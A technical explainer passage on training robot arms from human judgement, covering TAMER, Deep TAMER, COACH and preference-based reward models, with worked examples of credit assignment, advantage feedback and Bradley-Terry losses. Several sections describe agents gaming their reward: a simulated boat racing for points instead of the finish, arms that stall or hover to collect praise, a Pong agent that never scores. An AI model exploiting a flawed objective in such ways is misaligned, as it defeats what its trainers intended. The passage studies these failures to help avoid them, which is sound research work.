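# Training robots by human judgement: evaluative feedback and preference learning in simulated and real manipulation

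## What it means to train a robot by judging it

In training by human judgement, a person watches a robot and judges how well it acts, and a learning program uses those judgements to improve the robot's behaviour. This person is called the trainer, or in some papers the teacher, annotator or rater. The trainer does not program the robot or show it how to do the task. Judgements usually take one of two forms. In evaluative feedback, the trainer marks what the robot has just done, or proposes to do, as good, neutral or bad. In preference learning, the trainer watches two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. Researchers have used both on video-game characters, simulated walking machines, wheeled robots and robot arms that handle objects.

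Suppose a robot arm is holding a ball and has to drop it into a hoop. The person training it cannot write code or steer the arm, but she can see whether a movement brings the ball closer to the hoop. She can press one key for good movements and another for bad ones, or watch two short recordings of the arm and pick the better one. Zhang, Bansal and colleagues set this task in *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, both in simulation and on a real arm, and it is simple enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

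### State, action, policy, reward

The state is the information the robot's program has about the situation at one moment. Here it is four numbers, three for the gripper's position and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. The state does not include the hoop's position, so the program can learn where the hoop is only from the signals it receives. An action is also four numbers, a small movement along each of three axes and a command to the gripper. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It gives each possible action a probability, so the arm tries different actions.

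The task reward is a score that the task's designers define, such as 1 when the ball falls through the hoop and 0 at every other moment. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The arm acts, and the program records the reward and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total. The total is normally r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a ball that drops in after 50 steps adds about 0.61 to the total and one that drops in after 200 steps adds about 0.13, so faster policies score higher. But an arm that starts with random movements may never get the ball in, in which case every attempt scores 0 and the program has nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

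A human verdict on each movement supplies the missing feedback, but no one can watch every movement. Many methods therefore train a reward model, a network that learns from the trainer's verdicts and then scores everything else as the trainer would. TAMER, the best-known method for good and bad signals, learns to predict the signal itself. For comparisons, the network learns to give a higher score to the segment (a short stretch of recorded behaviour) that the trainer preferred.

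### Why the reward is hard to write

Rewarding the arm for getting close is an obvious fix for a sparse reward, but it can teach the arm never to finish the task. Suppose the arm gets 1 point for every step the ball spends above the hoop, and the attempt ends when the ball drops. At a discount of 0.99, hovering there forever is worth 100 points, so the arm learns never to let go if the bonus for dropping the ball is less than 100. The designer discovers this after training, raises the bonus, and may then find that the arm flings the ball from a distance.

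He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe reward writing as a loop in which the designer chooses a reward, encounters a situation where it rewards the wrong behaviour, revises it, and repeats. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, recount a well-known failure from a simulated boat race, in which the program learned to collect points by hitting targets along the track and never went for the finish. Designing rewards is harder for object manipulation, because the tasks are long and success comes only at the end. Designers therefore have to add hand-made intermediate rewards for each task, as *RARM* (2026) notes. They also have to combine speed, gentleness, accuracy and other goals into a single number, even though these goals conflict.

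Another obstacle is practical. A program can read the exact position of the ball in a simulator, but on a real table somebody has to mount a camera and write software to detect whether the ball went in.

This difficulty has shrunk now that language models can write reward functions. According to *RDA* (2026), such methods match or beat expert-written rewards on standard movement and manipulation tasks. Everyone agrees on what counts as success in those tasks, but if a person wants a robot to "hand me the cup the way I like it", someone still has to judge whether it did.

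### Judging, demonstrating, correcting

A person who knows how the task is done could instead teach it by demonstration or correction. In a demonstration, the trainer steers the arm by remote control or guides it by hand. In a correction, the arm acts by itself and the trainer steps in to change part of what it is doing, which is called an intervention. Corrections can be absolute, replacing the robot's action with the right one, or relative, giving only a direction such as "further left". *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) cites evidence that relative corrections take less mental effort than demonstrations.

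Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, distinguish corrections, which show a robot how to improve, from evaluations, which indicate how well it is doing. Evaluations carry much less information. A choice between two segments carries at most one bit, and a rating of good, neutral or bad carries at most about 1.6 bits. In contrast, one recorded moment of a ball-and-hoop demonstration supplies all four numbers of a suitable action, and a demonstration has many such moments. A robot that learns from evaluations has to find the right action by trial and error.

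People train robots by judging them mostly because they can judge things they cannot do. Steering an arm with many joints takes practice, guiding it by hand can be dangerous, and demonstrations are slow to collect. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, says that adapting a large pretrained robot model to a new task usually requires hundreds of good demonstrations. He also acknowledges that a robot trained by judgement may need to ask so many rounds of questions that ordinary users lose patience. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who helps athletes far more skilled than he is. The comparison is a little generous, because a real coach also gives corrections, such as "bend your knees", and could not coach well by saying only "good"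 and "bad".

Welte and Rayyes consider preference learning suited mainly to simulation, because preferences provide so little information that the robot must explore a great deal, sometimes unsafely. Whether that holds depends on how much the robot has to explore, which designers can reduce. For example, they can let the policy choose among primitive skills (ready-made movements such as pick, place or push), so that it only has to select a movement and where to perform it.

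Correcting and judging also overlap more than the definitions suggest. Some methods record only the fact that a trainer took over and train the robot to make takeovers rarer, so an intervention serves only as negative feedback. Bıyık objects that this discards the most useful information, which is what the person did after taking over.

### Four ways to test a method

Experiments on these methods differ in who or what judges the robot, and in whether the robot is simulated or a physical arm. The judge can be a person or a scripted trainer, which is a program that computes its answers from a known reward, a fixed rule or an already trained expert policy. The four combinations require vastly different amounts of resources.

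| Judge | Robot | Time | Safety | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted trainer | Simulated | Computer time only | No physical risk | Exact, if the random seeds are the same |
| Human trainer | Simulated | The trainer's hours | No risk from the robot | The robot resets; the person learns, tires and varies |
| Scripted trainer | Real | Robot hours, plus sensors to inform the program | The arm can hit things | The same judge each time, but objects and lighting shift |
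| Human trainer | Real | Robot hours and trainer's hours together | The arm can hit things with a person nearby | Poor on both sides |

A third kind of judge, the machine judge, is a trained model that scores or compares robot behaviour in place of a person. It usually takes images and text as input. This division groups it with the programs because no person is answering, but it does not need a known reward.

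*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a test in which five volunteers trained a simulated robot to open a window by comparing pairs of clips with the left and right arrow keys. The screen also showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so they were not judging by eye alone. They were allowed 400 comparisons, spread over the first 200,000 steps of training. At ten seconds each, the comparisons would take a little over an hour of human attention. A physical arm making ten moves a second would need about five and a half hours of continuous motion to complete the same 200,000 steps, plus the time to put the objects back.

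Studies with real arms involve fewer people. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), one person trained the arm twice on each of three tasks. Zhang, Bansal and colleagues had six people per task, and on the real arm they left out the condition in which the trainer judges every step, because it would have taken too long. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers navigation and assistance robots as well as arms. It included only studies with real participants that measured effects on both robot and human. Of the 20 studies that qualified, it lists ten as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger.

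Evaluating a trained policy on hardware also takes a lot of resources. Researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). If an arm succeeds in 14 trials out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 46 to 88 per cent. A test this small can reliably detect only large differences between methods.

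Scripted trainers in simulation are an attractive alternative to human ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, call real human input "prohibitive" for trying out algorithms quickly. They averaged each result over ten training runs, which would have taken ten sets of sessions with human trainers. Their second reason was that when the answers come from a known reward, the researcher can calculate afterwards how much of that reward the robot earns. This is impossible with a human trainer, because nobody has access to the reward in her head. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, add that programs need no recruitment or ethics approval and can be reset between experiments, so that nothing carries over from one to the next.

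Tests with a scripted trainer were the easiest to run, so they became the norm. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) describes the scripted trainer as the standard assumption in earlier work that learns from preferences during training, and calls it a compromise.

People train robots by judging them because some tasks have a reward that nobody can write. But a scripted trainer works only where somebody has already written the reward or solved the task, as Bignold and colleagues acknowledge, so most tests of the method use the tasks that need it least. The tests are still useful, because a method that fails with a tireless and consistent judge is unlikely to do better with a tired one, but success is harder to interpret.

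Simulated results are also uncertain because of the simulation gap, the difference between what a method achieves in simulation and on a physical robot. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) observes that contact, soft objects and visual realism still carry over imperfectly, and most of a gripper's work involves contact. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a better simulation score into better performance on a real robot.

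### Two meanings of "human-like"

The phrase "human-like behaviour" turns up in this literature with two unrelated meanings.

Human-like behaviour in a robot is behaviour that people judge natural, or done as a person would do it. An arm can drop a ball into a hoop every time and still move so jerkily that bystanders step back. Welte and Rayyes describe a 2023 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which the trainer saw two motions of a robot hand and chose the more human-like one. The policy could already do the task, and the preferences were used to change how it moved.

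A scripted trainer is realistic if its answers match those that people give. Bignold and colleagues say that a simulated user should be noisy where people are noisy, and should sometimes do unlikely things that a real user might do. Realism in this sense describes the judge, not the robot's movement.

Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the other. A program could copy human answers about the hoop almost perfectly, including late key presses and mistakes, and still train an arm whose movements look mechanical. The two also need different evidence. A researcher can check a scripted trainer by collecting human answers to the same questions and counting how many match. To find out whether a motion looks natural, the researcher has to ask people, because their opinion is what is being measured.

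### From software agents to arms

The idea predates the present wave of robot learning. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi name Cobot, a software agent of the early 2000s whose many users jointly supplied its reward, as one of the first cases. Their survey also reports an early problem with positive and negative signals, which people give unpredictably and stop giving once the agent has learned the task. TAMER followed in 2008. Its inventors at the University of Texas at Austin defined the general problem as finding the best policy for a task from a stream of states and a trainer's occasional positive and negative signals. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used comparisons between short clips to train neural networks in Atari games and simulated robotics. *B-Pref* provided a common set of simulated tests for preference learning in 2021, and by 2023 Hiranaka and colleagues had a person press keys to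 train a real arm to sweep a toy into a dustpan. Current work, including Bıyık's, has the more ambitious aim of large pretrained robot models that leave the factory with general abilities and are then adjusted by their owners at home.

When owners train robots at home, a person is judging a physical robot, which is the combination researchers are least able to test. The evidence needs to show how far results from a program judging a simulated arm still hold when a person does the judging, when the arm is physical, and when both change at once.

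## How a robot learns from good and bad signals

When the person training the ball-and-hoop arm presses the "good" key, the program receives only the number +1 and the time of the key press. She may have meant that the last movement was the right one, or just that it was better than what the arm usually does. She may also have been awarding a point and expecting the arm to collect as many as it can. The designer of an algorithm for evaluative feedback has to choose one of these meanings, and the choice largely determines what the robot learns.

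*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives exact definitions of the three meanings a trainer's feedback can have. Reward feedback is the task reward for that step. Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback is how much better the action is than the robot's current behaviour. Reward feedback is the most convenient for an engineer, because existing reinforcement learning algorithms can use the numbers unchanged, but it goes badly wrong when the numbers come from people.

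### TAMER, step by step

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats each signal as a judgement of an action. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) first applied the method to Tetris, where the program places less than one piece a second and the trainer can judge each placement before the next. Most robots act faster than that, so *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added a way to handle delayed signals. It tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and a person needs at least 0.2 seconds to react, so every signal arrives after the car has started its next action.

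The program begins by dividing the signal among recent actions. Knox and Stone assume a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and an action's credit is the probability that the delay falls within the time that action lasted. For Mountain Car they took every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the key press comes exactly at the end of a step, the credits are:

| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
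|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s before the key press | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Next, the program fits a predictor Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of curve-fitting that predicts house prices from floor area. For a signal h and credits wᵢ, the loss to minimise is

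½ (h − Σ wᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ))².

Suppose the signal is +1 and the current predictions for the three actions with credit are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, most recent first. Their weighted sum is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and the loss is 0.32. The program adjusts the predictor to shrink that error, and actions with more credit influence the adjustment more. The program leaves the predictor unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, because she may have looked away or already be satisfied.

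Finally, the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. This works even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly. Knox and Stone also found that the robot didn't need to try actions at random. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer's negative feedback lowers the prediction for that action until another has a higher one, and the robot tries that action instead. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

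Nine people trained Tetris programs this way, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. None of the self-taught programs in the comparison had cleared more than five lines by then. The human signals made learning much faster, but the best self-taught program eventually played better than the human-trained ones, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

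### Deep TAMER

TAMER's original predictor was linear, a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a deep neural network that takes raw images as input, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Two successive game images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for the network to learn to interpret from a trainer's few key presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained part of the network, without any human signals, to compress the images to 100 numbers, so that only the small remaining part had to learn from the trainer. The program also stored every signal and reused it many times. People gave a signal about once every 25 steps, and the program made an extra update from the stored signals every 10 steps.

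After 15 minutes and roughly 1,000 signals, all nine trainers had a program that bowled at least as well as they did, and six of the programs bowled better. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time.

Warnell and colleagues also changed the loss to w[Ĥ(s, a) − h]², computed separately for each action. TAMER's loss requires only that the weighted sum of the predictions match the signal. With the credits in the table, predictions of 4, 0 and 0 give a weighted sum of 1 and no error, although the two actions most likely to have earned the praise are predicted to get none. The newer loss pulls the prediction for every action with credit towards +1. This better fits the idea that the person is judging a single action, but it also pulls the predictions for neighbouring actions that did not earn the praise towards +1.

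The assumed delay between an action and its feedback affected how well the program learned. Bowling trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. A distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested assigns only about 1 per cent of the credit to anything more than two seconds old. A flat distribution reaching back four seconds assigns more than half of the credit to that period, and it trained better bowlers. The trainer of a robot arm might likewise judge each movement or wait to see whether the ball goes in, and these two habits require different time windows. Some later methods reduce the problem by changing when the person judges. Hiranaka and colleagues ask for a verdict on a whole primitive skill, and Zhang, Bansal and colleagues let the program choose when to ask.

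### Why TAMER looks no further ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future reward, but TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, so only the signal for the immediate action counts. Knox and Stone argue that this can work for a robot that has to plan because the trainer has already done the planning. She marks a movement towards the hoop as good because she knows where it leads, so a program that also added up the praise it expected later would count the future twice.

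Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that training a robot on verdicts makes more work for the trainer, who has to micromanage it. The robot learns what to do without learning the goal, so if someone blocks its usual path to the hoop, it needs new verdicts for the detour. A robot that valued reaching the hoop, and could predict the effects of its movements, could find a way round by itself.

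### Praise that teaches a robot to stall

It is tempting, then, to treat the trainer's signals as ordinary reward and let the robot look ahead. Suppose she gives +1 for every step that looks sensible, and the discount factor is 0.99. An arm that finishes the task in five steps collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9.

If the trainer keeps rewarding an arm for circling near the hoop because it looks sensible, the arm can collect a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 by circling forever. This is as much as the hovering arm collected in the earlier example, so this arm also learns to stall. The earlier arm stalled because its reward was badly written, while this one stalls because the trainer was encouraging. To make dropping the ball through the hoop more rewarding than stalling, she would have to press the "good" key more than a hundred times as the ball drops.

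A lower discount factor, γ, reduces the incentive to stall. If finishing earns 10 points and every other approved step earns 1, stalling indefinitely earns more than finishing only when 1/(1 − γ) is more than 10, which means γ is above 0.9. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that nearly all earlier researchers had used factors between 0.7 and 0.9, apparently without remarking on it. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away still shrank to 13 per cent of its value.

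Knox and Stone then tested the idea on predictors learned from 19 people who had trained Mountain Car. A reinforcement learning program used each predictor as its reward function, with a range of discount factors. At a factor of 1, all 19 predictors led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top in the time allowed. At 0.99, 18 of them did. The cars that failed also collected more predicted praise than those that succeeded, so the algorithm was maximizing its objective correctly and the objective itself was wrong. The 19 people had been training TAMER, which considers only the next signal, and Knox and Stone suspected that this had affected how they gave praise, so they ran a further experiment in which people trained robots that already took later signals into account.

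A robot can collect more praise by stalling, because finishing the task ends the praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, removed that incentive by treating the task as one that never ends. When the robot reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and praise from the next round still counts towards the value of finishing this one. In the example above, finishing and stalling are then both worth 100, and any extra praise at the goal makes finishing worth more. With this change, people successfully trained robots to take distant future praise into account in simple tasks. The method recalculated the value of every state in turn. When the program instead updated mostly the states near the robot's current position, as it might have to in a larger task, generous praise caused problems again.

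### COACH: praise for improvement

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, reject an assumption built into TAMER, that an action deserves the same signal however well the robot is doing. On their account, people compare the action with the robot's current habit. The mathematical form of this comparison is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

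where Q is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual, and V is the average of Q over the actions it might take, weighted by how often it takes them.

Suppose the arm can move away from the hoop, sideways or towards it, and these moves are worth 0, 4 and 10. At first the arm nearly always moves away.

| Stage | How often: away / sideways / towards | Average value V | Signal for sideways | Signal for towards |
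|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.7 | +3.3 | +9.3 |
| Middle | 20% / 40% / 40% | 5.6 | −1.6 | +4.4 |
| Late | 1% / 4% / 95% | 9.66 | −5.66 | +0.34 |

Praise for the best movement falls from 9.3 to almost zero, although the movement has not changed. The arm gets praise for the sideways movement while that is an improvement, and punishment once it can do better. Animal trainers deliberately do the same, rewarding a rough attempt at first and demanding more later.

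MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no predictor of the signal. It changes the policy directly. If π(s, a) is the probability of the action, θ the policy's adjustable numbers, f the signal and α a small learning rate, the update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Moving θ along the gradient ∇π makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. An action the robot takes 90 per cent of the time receives nine times as many updates as one it takes 10 per cent of the time, and dividing by π corrects for this by making the updates to frequent actions smaller.

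If a trainer is generous and adds the same amount to every signal in a given state, whatever the action, the extra updates cancel out on average under this rule, but not when the signals are treated as rewards. The extra updates still add noise, and they don't cancel out if she is generous only when the robot does something interesting.

To handle delayed feedback, COACH applies each signal to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of them trained it with a game controller whose buttons gave −1, +1 or +4. The weight halved about every half second for a +1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for a +4. That was longer than any training session, so a single +4 could reinforce everything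 the robot had done to reach its goal. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong meaning

TAMER learned only three of the five behaviours on the same robot, and it kept forgetting. The table shows how this can happen. Early on, TAMER would learn to predict feedback of +9.3 for moving towards the hoop and +3.3 for moving sideways. As the arm improves, the trainer praises the right movement less, so the predicted feedback for it drops. Once that prediction falls below 3.3, the arm moves sideways again, even though the trainer still mildly approves of the right movement.

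MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They used many rapid rewards to train the TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and they trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a larger reward, so the single reward lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

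The conference version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* adds a more systematic test. Scripted trainers gave three kinds of signal to three algorithms, including Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that adds up future reward. The algorithms had to find their way around a row of penalty squares on a small grid. Each combination of signal and algorithm ran 99 times.

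| Signal from the scripted trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned the route | Could fail | Poor, unless signals also reached earlier actions |
| Verdict on each action | Looped to avoid finishing | Best | Nearly as good |
| Improvement on current behaviour | 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Q-learning fails with verdicts because of the same stalling problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeatedly stepping forward for +1 and back for 0 has a discounted return of about 50, while walking straight to the goal has a return of about 12.

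Shah and colleagues reached a different result on their own grid, where Q-learning did well with all three kinds of signal. Their proof for verdicts assumes that the task never ends, so obeying the trainer never stops the praise. It doesn't cover tasks that stop at the goal. They also showed that COACH can settle on the wrong behaviour because it leaves out the discount factor. A robot trained this way will favour a large distant reward over a smaller near one even when the discount makes the near one better. Their corrected version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of signal, though possibly only to a policy that small changes cannot improve. But it maximises the discounted sum of the signals, so an encouraging trainer could presumably teach it to stall as well.

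Based on these tests, COACH is the safest choice when nobody knows what the trainer means by her signals. The tests cannot show what human trainers mean, because a program generated the signals to match each definition.

### Arms that move continuously

In Tetris and Bowling, and on the TurtleBot, the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Deep TAMER's network has one output per action, four in Bowling, and the agent takes the action with the highest output. An arm whose action is four numbers has no such list, because even with only ten settings per number there would be 10,000 combinations to compare at every step.

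One solution is to train a second network, the actor, against the feedback predictor. The actor takes the state and outputs a movement, and the program adjusts the actor to raise the predicted signal. If the predictor gives 0.2 for a movement of 1 centimetre and 0.3 for 1.1 centimetres, the actor's next movement will be slightly longer. Knox and Stone credit Vien and Ertel with extending TAMER to continuous actions in 2012 with an actor-critic algorithm, in which the critic scores the actor's actions. With such methods, the actor may drift towards movements the trainer has never judged, where high predictions are unreliable, though she can correct this if she is still watching.

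COACH already has an explicit policy, so it needs no predictor. Suppose the arm's sideways movements average 2 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the arm happens to move 3 centimetres. At a learning rate of 0.1, praise shifts the average to 2.1 and punishment shifts it to 1.9. The punishment is much less informative, because it discourages one movement without indicating a better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks, with signals of only −1, 0 or 1. A trainer with those three options can't express the difference between 9.3 and 4.4, and can show fading praise only by pressing the key less often.

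A different method for continuous control is also called COACH. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it as learning both a policy and a prediction of the trainer's feedback, and using that prediction to set the size of each change to the policy. The trainer gives relative corrections, such as "more" or "less", rather than judging actions as good or bad.

Designers can also shrink the problem, as primitive skills do for an arm. For robot hands, Welte and Rayyes cite work by Ben Amor and colleagues in which five numbers were enough to describe the relevant grasping movements, although detailed models of the human hand have 20 or more joint movements.

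### Adding a task reward

A task reward is correct by definition, but it is sometimes too sparse to learn from quickly. Human signals cover nearly every action, though people make mistakes. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways of combining the two on Mountain Car, using predictors from two human trainers, one typical and one the best of 19.

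The most effective method used the predictor only to choose actions. The car took the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a), where Q is the program's own estimate of future task reward. The weight w shrank by 2 per cent after each attempt, so it halved about every 34 attempts. The trainer's opinion influenced what the car tried but never entered Q, and the effect of a mistaken opinion faded as w shrank. The second most effective method let the predictor choose the action outright, with a probability that shrank in the same way. Adding the predicted signal to the task reward, with a shrinking weight, also helped. Feeding the prediction to the program as an extra input made learning worse.

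Nearly all the combinations also worked better when the program's starting estimates of Q were low. Programmers often start Q too high so that every untried action looks attractive and the robot explores. With high starting estimates, though, each action the trainer recommends looks disappointing as soon as the car tries it, and the untried bad actions look better.

Another of the eight methods rewarded the car for moving into states where the predictor expected high praise, and penalized it by the same amount for leaving them. A loop then produced no net reward, which removed the incentive to stall, but the method barely helped. Knox and Stone infer that human signals carry information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better to be in. This counts against interpreting the signals as reward, although these trainers too had been working with TAMER,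 which does not use information about states.

*Policy Shaping* (2013) treats each signal as fallible evidence about which action is right. Suppose a trainer is right 80 per cent of the time and has marked an action good twice and never bad. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94 per cent. The robot can combine that probability with what it has learned from the task reward, without adding the trainer's signals to the reward itself.

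### Which meaning fits real trainers

The readings lead to different predictions about how people give feedback. If signals are verdicts, a trainer should mark the same movement the same way in the first minute and the twentieth. If they measure improvement, her praise should fade as the robot improves, and she should start punishing movements she used to praise. Fading praise alone is weak evidence, because a tired trainer also gives fewer signals. A change from praise to punishment is harder to explain by tiredness, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that people training a virtual dog tended to praise a step when the dog had previously done worse and to punish the same step when it had not.

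Knox and Stone suspect that trainers adjust to the algorithm they are training, so recordings of human signals may not show how people would train a robot that learns differently. If a robot forgets what it has learned whenever its trainer praises it less, she may learn to keep praising it. Her signals would then look like steady verdicts on its behaviour, even if she would have eased off with a robot that remembered.

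## How a robot learns from comparisons

A trainer who presses "good" or "bad" needs a standard to judge by, and her standard may shift as the robot improves. If she picks the better of two recordings instead, she can judge them against each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores, especially for simulated robots. Most later work starts from their method and changes one part of it.

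### The loop

The program trains two neural networks, the policy and a reward model, by repeating four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the program records its attempts.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from the recordings and shows them to the trainer, who picks the better one, calls them equal or says she can't compare them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward, which produces new attempts to compare.

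Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, so the robot kept practising while the trainer answered. Their trainers watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to give each answer. They judged less than 1 per cent of the robot's experience. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame of video. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a moment to work out what they were looking at.

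The trainer has to keep answering questions throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only from early behaviour, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. The researchers therefore spread the questions throughout training, asking most often at the beginning.

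### From answers to scores

The reward model gives every step a score, and the scores in a segment add up to a total R. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns two totals into the probability that the trainer prefers segment 1:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Only the difference between the totals matters. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

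Training adjusts the model to make the trainer's answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to her answer. Suppose the model's scores for the steps in one clip of the ball-and-hoop arm add up to 3, and those in the other add up to 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that she prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If she does prefer it, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. If she prefers the second, the loss is −ln(0.27) = 1.31. The surprising answer also has more influence, because training adjusts the difference between the totals in proportion to 0.73 after a surprising answer and 0.27 after an expected one. If she calls the clips equal, the program averages the two losses, which pulls the totals together.

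The evaluator's answer applies to a whole clip, but the robot needs a score for each step. The reward model can estimate these scores because similar moments appear in many clips. If the evaluator keeps preferring clips in which the gripper opens above the hoop, the score for opening it there rises. Scores don't rise for moments that are equally common in preferred and rejected clips.

Trainers also sometimes press the wrong key. If the two clips' total scores differ by 10 and the trainer picks the worse clip by accident, the loss is 10, and the program will distort the scores to fit that one mistake. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

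### What comparisons leave open

If the reward model adds 5 to the score of every step, the totals of two 20-step clips both rise by 100 and the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot reveal such a constant.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if all attempts last equally long, but not if the task ends when the robot succeeds. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the ball drops, so the arm should drop it quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step and leaves every predicted answer unchanged, but now the arm earns most by never letting go. Generous praise produced the same stalling. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, and they also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox,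 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force all attempts to the same length. In the paper's grid tasks, which ended at a goal, the standard method failed catastrophically unless the researchers corrected for the problem.

A trainer who never makes a mistake can show which outcomes are better without showing by how much. Suppose the arm can put the ball down safely for 0 points or throw it, which succeeds half the time. A miss loses 10 points. If a hit scores 11, throwing averages 0.5 points and is the right choice, but if a hit scores 9, throwing averages -0.5. A perfectly consistent trainer who judges by points prefers a hit to a safe ball and a safe ball to a miss in both cases, so the robot can't learn from her answers whether to throw. Knox and colleagues prove this with a similar gamble. A trainer who reverses her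 preference more often when clips are closer in value gives more information, because the robot can estimate the gaps from how often she does so.

### Choosing what to ask

Each answer gives at most one bit of information about what the trainer wants, so 700 answers give less than 90 bytes. Many answers give far less than one bit because the program could have predicted them. Most methods are therefore designed to ask about pairs whose answers the program can't predict.

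Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

A more exact rule chooses the pair with the largest expected information gain. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction p, in bits, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The gain is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of each model's own prediction. With two reward models, it works out like this:

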